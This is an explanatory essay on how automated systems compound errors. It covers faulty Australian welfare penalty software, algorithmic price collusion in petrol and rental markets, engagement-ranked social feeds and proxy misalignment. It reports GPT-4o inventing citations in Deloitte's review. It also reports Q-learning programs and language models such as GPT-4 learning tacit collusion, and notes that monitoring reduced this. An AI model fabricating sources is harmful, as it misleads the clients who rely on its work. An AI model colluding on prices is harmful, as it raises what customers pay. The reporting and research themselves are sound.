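Most of the delay in fixing the first two faults came after someone had found them. DEWR's IT staff identified the first in April 2020, but the department took more than three years to fix it. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), part of a review that DEWR commissioned, instead describes both as undetected until July 2023. The two accounts may be compatible, since the department's own checks showed in July 2023 that the faults had led to wrong penalties. If so, IT staff knew about the first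 fault for years before anyone worked out its effect on people.

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) describes a list of more than 370 business rules, many with no clear link to the law or policy behind them. It found that programmers had often written changes directly into the code, bypassing the part of the system meant to hold the rules. This left thousands of lines of duplicate, conflicting or needlessly complicated code. To find out why the system had penalised someone, staff had to work backwards from the software. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) also had no dedicated budget for maintaining the system. The report contained false references, but its findings about the software rest mainly on interviews, internal documents and an examination of the code.

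Unlike in Robodebt, errors accumulated here, and there are signs that they led to further errors. The repair of earlier faults caused the fault that affected 73 people, though this is the only confirmed case of a repair causing a new fault. Deloitte expected further changes to the code to cause more errors, because each change made the system harder to understand. In two of the three incidents that Deloitte examined, the software correctly followed its 2018 design, but the designers had misunderstood the policy.

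The confirmed faults affected a little over 2,000 people, far fewer than Robodebt did, but the full number may be higher. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a statement from welfare groups, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) said the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under rules it later paused. Those rules include the one on getting back in touch with employment services, where the software allowed two days too few. Most of the people who lost payments may also have missed the correct deadline, so the fault could have affected only a small share of them.

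### Pausing and restarting the penalties

In July 2024, DEWR paused cancellations for people in the Penalty Zone. It paused cancellations for failing to get back in touch that September, and two more kinds of penalty in March 2025. After the September decision, the software cancelled another 45 people's payments because of errors in the department's internal processes. DEWR then had staff check the system by hand every day.

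In DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, published in August 2026, the department's secretary promised to restart penalties only once satisfied that the decisions and the software would comply with the law. DEWR says two penalties restarted on 26 October 2026, so it can again cancel the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks and suspend the payments of people who refuse work. It expects to restart the other penalties in early 2027, and has begun inviting people to claim compensation for wrongful cancellations.

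Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that DEWR said it was introducing the necessary IT changes and better training. Welfare groups replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) describes a survival guide that the Antipoverty Centre published that week to help recipients understand their rights.

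The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also required the secretary to set rules for the fair use of technology in employment services, covering matters such as bias, privacy and natural justice. These rules were still a draft when the penalties restarted more than four years later, and DEWR had consulted the public on them only the month before.

Private companies can cause wrong penalties too, not just the software. They supervise most jobseekers under government contracts and decide whether someone had a valid reason for missing a task. In a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman recommended that DEWR monitor trends in these companies' decisions.

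### A review with invented sources

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine whether the TCF worked as law and policy required, under a contract worth A$440,000 (Briefly, *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*). Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, later read the report and found that it cited a nonexistent book (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report attributed the book to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, but Rudge had never heard of it and the title was outside her field.

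The report also misquoted Amato's case, which ended Robodebt. It misspelled the judge's name and attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders. In emails released by DEWR (2025), a journalist points out that the orders contain neither those sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers. In three places, the report gave Amato's case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

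DEWR staff had looked at the footnotes before the report was final. On 1 July 2025 an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. Most of those links were broken only by a stray space in the address. The invented sources generally had no link, so checking for broken links could not have exposed them, and someone would have had to search for the books and articles.

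After the press reported the errors, staff checked the references one by one. In the shorter of Deloitte's two documents, they marked 13 of the 45 references for review. Some had only a wrong date or name, but staff could not find others anywhere. Across the two documents, the untraceable references included articles attributed to Carney and to Whiteford, who had both warned about Robodebt in 2017. The check still missed errors. For example, staff marked as accurate a reference that placed a real article by Carney in the wrong law journal, although elsewhere in the same spreadsheet they marked the same article as accurate with the right journal.

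Deloitte issued corrected versions in September 2025 and disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on DEWR's computing account. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" but did not mention AI. Language models are known to invent books and quotations, so AI is the likely source of those in the report. The firm repaid its final instalment, reportedly A$98,000, according to Compliance Week's *AI hallucinations in Deloitte Australia report highlight important role for compliance*. A few months earlier, Britain's accounting regulator had warned that the largest firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits.

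Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings. This is probably true of the main finding about the software, since the Ombudsman's investigation also showed that the software left no room for discretion. The legal arguments are harder to trust. The longer report cited the invented Crawford book for several points, and Deloitte proposed to replace it each time with the same chapter from another book. It also proposed to replace an article about social security, which DEWR staff concluded did not exist, with a real one about the office of the Information Commissioner. If the arguments could stay the same after such changes, they cannot have depended much on the sources.

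DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the longer report, records another round of corrections in February 2026. The September version of the shorter document also contains an arithmetic error unrelated to references. It gives the number of people whose payments were suspended over three months as about 194,670, "or on average, 48,667 per month", which is the total divided by four instead of three.

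## Pricing algorithms in petrol and rental markets

Unlike Robodebt, pricing software can leave people worse off even when its calculations are correct, it does what its owner asked, and nobody has broken a promise. Shopkeepers buy it to increase their profit. Customers rely on competition to correct prices that get too high, because the shop across the road can charge less. If both shops' programs learn that undercutting is not profitable, prices rise and stay up.

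Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high by reacting to each other, without an agreement. Competition law mostly deals with agreements. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that a firm that simply adopts pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rose as a result. Authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought it would be extremely hard for people to achieve.

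### Two programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs could learn to collude. In the simulated market, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Every round, each seller's program picks one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. If both charge about 1.47, the competitive price, neither could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Their combined profit is highest if both charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

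Each program's reward is its own profit for the round. The programs cannot communicate, and they start with no knowledge of the market. They use Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table estimating the total future profit from charging each possible price in each situation. A profit's value falls by 5% for each round it is delayed. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 table entries.

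After each round the program updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

Suppose an entry is 5.00, the round brings a profit of 0.30, and the best entry for the new situation is 5.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. In each round, the program either charges the price with the highest estimate or picks one at random. The share of random picks falls from 100% at the start to about 2% after a million rounds.

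Suppose both programs charge 1.78 and one happens to try 1.50. It wins extra customers for that round. In the next round, both programs use their separate table entries for one high and one low price. If the other program has found that a low price is most profitable in that situation, the first program's gain is short-lived, and its estimated profit from cutting the price falls. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the two tables adjust to each other until both programs charge high prices and respond to any cut with a cut of their own. Nobody programmed this response, which economists call punishment.

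To check this, the team ran 1,000 sessions and then forced one of the trained programs to lower its price for a single round. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the other program then cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut cost the program that made it 3–4% of its future profit on average, and more than 95% of such cuts lost money.

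The programs' profits averaged 85% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. In the model, the monopoly profit is about 51% above the competitive profit, so the programs earned about 44% more than they would have by competing. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, about a fifth above the competitive price.

The programs evidently could learn to compete when no other strategy was worthwhile, which suggests that their high prices were not simply the result of poor learning. When the team removed their memory of past prices, so that they could not react to a price cut, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Profits also fell, to 16% on the same scale, when the programs gave future profit much less weight.

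An obvious objection is that the programs learn too slowly for real markets. They typically needed between 400,000 and several million rounds to settle. At five minutes a round, a million rounds would take nine and a half years, and few markets stay the same for that long. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that profits began to rise long before the programs had finished learning. Firms can also train their software in advance, though this helps less than one might expect because each pair of programs had found its own way to coordinate. When the team matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

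New rivals are a bigger obstacle. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, and many price cuts became profitable again. Nothing else the team tried hindered collusion as much. This test probably understates the effect of entry, because the newcomer arrived by chance. In a real market, high profits attract newcomers, and they may use different software or none.

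### German petrol stations

Petrol stations are a good place to look for the same effect outside a simulation. New stations take a long time to build, and German stations have to disclose their prices, which helps drivers find cheap petrol but also lets software track every rival's prices.

Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there was no public list of stations using it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption from behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer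 of 2017.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that do not, perhaps because their local market is already changing. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that headquarters was promoting it, since that promotion should have little to do with conditions at any single station. Using this measure, the team found that adoption raised margins (the gap between a station's price and its costs) by about 15% on average, according to the summary by Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors.

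Margins can rise for reasons other than weaker competition. Software might forecast demand better, or charge more when drivers care less about price. Those advantages would also help a station with no rival nearby. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with rivals, which suggests that competition had weakened. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in similar markets where none had. A trial at just one of those stations would have shown no harm.

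The price changes resembled the punishments in the simulation. Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Its response to price rises did not change.

In a working-paper version of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. The delay is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, but owners might also have needed a year to get the settings right. In either case, a regulator who checked after six months would have found no increase in margins.

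Prices can also rise without any learned punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers and built a model in which some sellers can change prices faster than others. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if it knows that a fast rival's software will match the cut almost at once, so both end up charging more. Calvano and colleagues mention a third possibility, "collusion by mistake", in which a program that ignores rivals when it estimates demand can underestimate how many customers a high price drives away.

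The German data are not enough to fully separate these explanations. They also do not show which software each station used, so some neighbouring stations may have bought the same program from the same supplier. Drivers pay the same either way, but a regulator needs to know which explanation is correct, because two separate programs that learned to match each other would need a different remedy from one supplier that coordinates its customers.

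### Language models as price-setters

A language model needs far fewer rounds than a Q-learning program because it has already been trained on a vast amount of text, including much about business, whereas a Q-learning program starts with an empty table. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a market much like the one in the Q-learning study. Each round, the model received recent market data and its notes from earlier rounds, then chose a price. Within 300 rounds, prices had settled well above the competitive level.

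The team also tested two versions of the instructions. Both told the model to put long-run profit first, and neither mentioned collusion. One added that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both versions. With the first, prices were higher and the model's notes showed more concern about starting a price war. A shop owner could write either sentence without thinking of collusion, and an investigator would find nothing improper in it.

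GPT-4 is now an old model, but researchers have found similar behaviour in newer experiments. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and decided how much of each to make. In the original, the models divided the market without communicating directly, each concentrating on different products. The new study tested several combinations of models, including pairs from different companies. Adding a written ban on collusion to the instructions made no reliable difference, but a system that monitored the firms and penalised signs of coordination cut severe collusion from half of the runs to about 6%.

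*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) also found lasting tacit collusion between language models. It suggests a simpler remedy for markets with a few dominant sellers, because making just those sellers respond competitively was enough to disrupt the collusion.

These are still small artificial markets, usually with a handful of sellers and stable demand. But the objection about speed mostly no longer holds, because a few hundred rounds would take less than a year if prices changed daily.

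### RealPage and shared rental data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. While the German petrol stations could see only each other's public prices, RealPage collected private data from competing landlords. The US Department of Justice alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that RealPage used these data to help landlords align their rents. Asking rents may not reflect discounts, such as a free month quietly offered to fill an empty flat. Software with data on vacancies and what tenants actually pay can take such discounts into account.

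RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gives the company 180 days to stop using other landlords' private data when its software recommends a rent, with a narrow exception for buildings that have little history of their own. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. A court-appointed monitor checks that the company complies. The federal settlement involved no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025).

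One of the less prominent terms now requires the software's limit on daily changes to a recommended rent to be the same for increases and decreases. If the software could raise a rent by 5% a day but lower it by only 1%, rents would follow the market up quickly and down slowly. This systematic error would make rents too high on average, even if the underlying forecasts were unbiased.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that pricing software cost tenants in the buildings that used it an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the cost of coordination among landlords lower, at about $25 a month. On a rent of $1,700, the two estimates come to about 4% and 1.5%. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords who used the software raised rents faster when demand was strong but cut them faster when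 it was weak, which kept more flats occupied.

Tenants brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The money is for people who rented in the affected buildings between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing. If the White House estimate is right, the fund covers less than a tenth of the cost for 2023 alone. A group of states is still pursuing separate claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

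### What the new laws forbid

The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual" after the federal settlement. Several states have gone further. New York's ban on certain rent-setting software, which took effect on 15 December 2025 (Foley & Lardner, 2025), treats the software's use by several landlords as collusion. Connecticut followed on 1 January 2026 with a law against using "a revenue management device" to set rents or occupancy levels (Baker McKenzie, 2026). In July 2026, New Jersey became the fourth state with a ban. Its law prohibits landlords from sharing the sensitive price and vacancy data that the software relies on, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *New Jersey bans RealPage-style algorithmic rent-setting* (2026).

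California's law, also in force since 1 January 2026, is broader because it covers pricing software in general, but narrower because it mainly forbids using or distributing that software as part of an agreement that restrains trade, according to Squire Patton Boggs. It also forbids pressuring another firm into adopting such software. Seattle, Philadelphia, San Francisco and several other cities have their own bans on rent-setting software.

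*Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026) argues that these laws are vague and that pricing software is not harmful in itself. It says the effect on consumers depends on the data the software uses and the goals its makers give it. The evidence on rents partly supports this, since the software that raised some rents also lowered others when flats stood empty. But the German petrol stations' prices were public, so limits on private data would have made no difference there, and each station's goal was ordinary profit. The California law might not cover a similar case either, because programs that separately learn to match each other's prices have made no agreement.

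Courts have not settled how to treat shared pricing software. Baker McKenzie (2025) compare two cases against Yardi, another maker of rental software. A federal court let a claim proceed on the theory that sharing a pricing algorithm can be unlawful price-fixing in itself. A California court ruled for Yardi after considering evidence from the program's source code. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can also demand a pricing program and test how it reacts to a rival's price cut, which they could never do with a human manager.

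### How far prices rise

The effect on an individual customer is usually modest. If a petrol station makes 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40% higher margin adds 4 cents, or about 3% of the price. Margins in a single market also stop growing at some point, because charging more than the monopoly price reduces profit: sellers lose more from departing customers than they gain from those who stay. In the simulation, profits rose for hundreds of thousands of rounds and then levelled off below the monopoly level.

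The number of affected markets can grow faster than the use of the software. In the German study, margins in small markets rose only where every station had adopted it. If stations adopt independently of their neighbours, both stations will have the software in 4% of two-station markets when 20% of all stations have it, in 25% when half do, and in 64% when 80% do. A fourfold rise in adoption, from 20% to 80%, would therefore mean a sixteenfold rise in the number of two-station markets where drivers pay more.

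## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies rank posts largely by *engagement*, meaning how likely people are to click on, comment on or share them, because what people value in a feed is harder to measure than profit. Petrol station owners can set their pricing software to maximise profit, which is what they actually want and is easy to measure.

### How the ranking works

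Each time someone opens the app, the software gathers posts it could show them and predicts how they would respond to each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter (now X) used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether someone would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each predicted chance by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

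Suppose a local newspaper publishes two posts, one with the new bus timetable and one accusing the council of hating drivers. A click has a weight of 1. The last two columns show each post's score when comments and shares each have a weight of 2 and when they each have a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
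| Bus timetable | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Accusation | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The timetable ranks first at the lower weight, but the accusation ranks well ahead of it at the higher weight, even though the readers are the same. The order flips when the weight passes 2.5, so a modest change to one number can reorder many feeds.

The accusation then collects more comments because more people see it. The newspaper's staff look at their engagement figures and write more posts like it. The software trains on the new responses, most of which are to posts it had placed near the top. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this loop and links misinformation and polarization to the weight platforms give to popularity.

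More data won't necessarily fix this. The simulated recommender that Pagan and colleagues studied could correct itself because its error was a wrong prediction, which it could check against people's clicks. In the newspaper example, the problem is the weights, even if every prediction is accurate. The company can't learn from clicks, however many it collects, whether a comment is really worth ten times as much as a click.

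Even a simple ranking can send attention to the wrong things. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, which ranked songs by unknown artists according to how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs took most of the downloads, and their popularity varied widely between otherwise identical groups of listeners. The researchers judged each song's quality from a group that saw no ranking, and found that quality poorly predicted success.

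### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company said that conversations with friends and family were better for people than passively watching videos. It also had a business reason, since comments, likes and shares had declined during 2017.

The Wall Street Journal published Facebook's weights in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a share with no added text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook adjusted these points according to how closely the people were connected. A long, furious comment could therefore count as much as 30 likes, and as much as a kind comment of the same length.

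According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among shared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking rewarded attacks on opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its total to 80%, and blamed the change in ranking. This is only one team's estimate, and politicians have other reasons to post negative messages. But it describes publishers changing what they write, which is the step in the loop that is hardest to observe from outside.

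Facebook revised the weights in its ranking formula several times. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that an "angry" emoji had once counted as much as five likes and that Facebook had cut its weight to zero by September 2020. The company's data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but used Facebook as much as before. In 2020, Facebook also stopped giving extra prominence to political and health posts that it expected people to share widely. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this change to other topics if it would noticeably reduce the company's metric of "meaningful social interactions", so protecting the metric had become a reason not to fix the problems it caused.

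In 2021 Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would show people more political content again.

The documents are good evidence that staff saw a problem and that correction was slow, but weaker evidence of how much harm the change did. Many come from employees whose job was to look for harm, and nobody outside the company could compare Facebook with a version that had kept the old weights. Facebook replied that political divisions in America had been growing since long before social media.

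### When an incomplete proxy makes people worse off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when pursuing an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, people care about several things and would like more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The software has a fixed goal that covers only some of these things, and it pursues that goal as far as possible.

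One of their examples is a feed scored on four qualities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Its total value is the sum of the four scores. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. The company tells its software to maximise only the first two scores. The table shows what could happen if no score can fall below zero.

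| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and the total value rise together, so anyone checking the results would be pleased. Then the total falls while the proxy keeps rising. As long as any diversity or well-being remains, the software can trade it for a little more revenue or engagement, so it continues until both are gone.

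Their main theorem covers cases where an omitted quality can fall much further. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If at least one omitted quality can also get bad enough, pursuing any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below any given level.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, that these conditions are both too weak and too strong to capture when proxies fail. They are too weak because the theorem shows only that people would be worse off if the omitted quality could fall low enough, and sometimes it can't. If all four scores in the example started at 3, the total would rise from 12 to 14.1, and people would end up better off despite losing all diversity and well-being. The conditions are too strong because they exclude every case in which there is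 a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too, as the table shows.

Neth proposes a different test. Maximising a proxy will eventually do harm if the proxy omits something whose fall to its minimum would make things worse than they are today, whatever else improved. The feed in the table meets this condition, because with no diversity it could score at most 17.3, less than the 18 it started with.

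The argument about feeds then becomes a factual one about whether they already provide something valuable that their ranking ignores, and whether losing it would outweigh any gain. Many people would say yes, but neither paper can settle this. Both results also concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. A real company might stop well before that point or change its weights.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as one remedy. They prove that regular updates can keep making people better off if each new proxy covers what matters most at the time and the software does not change the world faster than people can react. Neth objects that this requires measuring things that were too hard to measure in the first place. Neth's more modest suggestion is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Facebook's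 staff had some evidence of the direction by 2019, but the company kept most of the new system.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to test whether engagement ranking departs from what people want. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet. The second set reflected people's choices about whom to follow, so differences between the sets suggested an effect of the ranking.

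The tweets that Twitter's software picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores typically vary). They were also 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to political opponents. People felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side after reading them.

Overall, people liked the tweets the software chose slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that engagement ranking led people to spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, the tweets that held people's attention were not the ones they said they wanted to see.

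The team then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets by what each person said they wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want would therefore remove some of the anger from a feed, but it might also leave them hearing less from anyone they disagree with. However, the pool of tweets was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil posts from opponents.

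### Changing feeds during the 2020 election

Hostile posts might still do little lasting harm. Academics and Meta researchers tested this by changing people's feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. They published the first results in July 2023, and Meta had no power to block publication.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their feelings about the other party, did not change significantly.

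*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another of these experiments, which reduced the share of posts that came from people and groups with the user's politics. Among 23,377 users, this share fell to 36% in the treated group and stayed at 54% in the control group. The team found no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Treated users became more likely to respond to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly counteracted the change.

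A third experiment removed shared posts from Facebook feeds. Facebook's researchers had been right that these posts carried a lot of bad material, and removing them cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, according to Scimex. But it also cut political news by more than half, and people ended up knowing less about the news. Polarization did not change significantly.

These are large, careful studies, and they count against the idea that a feed quickly makes people more extreme. But Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the feed the researchers used for comparison was probably better than usual. Tech Policy Press also points out that people's views on important subjects are fairly stable, and that briefly changing one source of information while the others stay the same often has no measurable effect.

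### Field experiments on X

Two later experiments, run without the platform's help, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored political posts for eight signs of contempt for opponents or for democracy, such as support for political violence. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed in one experiment and added more such posts in the other.

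After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The team compares each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as estimated. People also reported more anger and sadness while reading feeds with more of these posts, but that effect was gone by the final survey.

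The extension had no significant effect on how much people used X. In these feeds, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This doesn't fit well with the common view that hostility itself keeps people engaged. But *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an older study of nearly 3 million posts by news media and members of Congress, in which people shared posts about political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. The two studies measured different kinds of post, so both could be right. If hostile posts bring a company little extra engagement, it could demote them and lose little.

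In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the users had previously used the chronological feed, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching on the ranked feed moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that these loyalties may take much longer than a few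 weeks to shift.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off probably has to do with the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. People who already followed accounts they had found through the algorithm kept following them after it was switched off. The team calculated that if the newly exposed people went back to a chronological feed, it would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

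Errors can therefore accumulate, because correcting X's ranking would not undo the choices people made under the old one. This could also explain why Meta's users changed so little when they left an algorithmic feed that many had used for years. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and might be easier to influence. The rightward shift is also specific to X in 2023, and the study can't separate the effect of engagement ranking from that of other choices the company made.

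A two-month experiment compared an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological feed with a third design that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly (Northwestern University, 2026). The third design reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

### What short trials can't measure

None of these trials lasted longer than three months, so none could show whether small effects compound over years. Suppose a feed makes people more hostile by 0.01 SD every three months, which is too little for almost any trial to detect. If none of that fades, the total reaches 0.4 SD in ten years. If a tenth of the accumulated hostility fades every three months, the total levels off at about 0.1 SD, and if half fades, at about 0.02 SD. A three-month trial would give much the same result in all three cases.

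The anger and sadness in Piccardi and colleagues' study faded quickly, and Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of political information on opinions are often small and temporary. Both suggest a loop gain well below 1 for moods and opinions. People seem to keep following accounts for much longer, so if feeds do have a compounding effect on individuals, it is more likely to come through the sources they pick up than through any single post.

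A trial on individuals also misses any effect that reaches everyone. Suppose 20% of political posts were hostile before engagement ranking, and publishers then adapted until 30% were. The ranking favours hostile posts, so people with an algorithmic feed see 35%. A researcher who moves some of them to a chronological feed will measure an effect of five percentage points instead of the full 15, because the other ten are in both feeds. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own study, and add that the ranking also influences whom people follow, which gradually changes the chronological feed too.

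These are fair objections to treating the Meta studies as proof that feeds are harmless, but they also make the claim of harm very hard to disprove. Anyone can answer a finding of no effect by saying that the real effect is slower or wider than the trial could detect. People could say the same even if feeds did nothing, so the possibility of a hidden effect is not evidence that one exists.

Much of the relevant evidence from outside the trials counts against a simple story of harm. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that changes to the feed affected long-standing Facebook members differently from new ones, a difference one might expect if Facebook steadily polarized its users. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared 12 rich countries over about four decades and found that hostility between parties had risen fastest in the United States and had fallen in several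 others, even though people in all of these countries use much the same platforms. Engagement ranking might still have increased polarization in some places, but it can't be enough on its own to polarize a country.

A better test would change the ranking for whole regions at different times and track what publishers write as well as what readers think. A long-run holdout, which keeps a group of users outside the ranking for years, would show slow effects on individuals, but those users would still be reading posts written for everyone else's feed. Only the platforms can run either kind of test at scale, and Facebook's change in 2018 would have been a good opportunity. If the company had introduced it in half of Poland's regions first, it could have checked whether local politicians there really did become more negative than those elsewhere.

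## Documents edited repeatedly by language models

Compounding errors are easier to measure in documents than in social media feeds, because researchers can pass a document through a language model dozens of times and compare the result with the original.

People now give language models whole editing jobs, such as reorganising a set of accounts, and often lack the time or knowledge to check every change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage this can do by testing 19 models on DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and sheet music.

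### Edits that should cancel out

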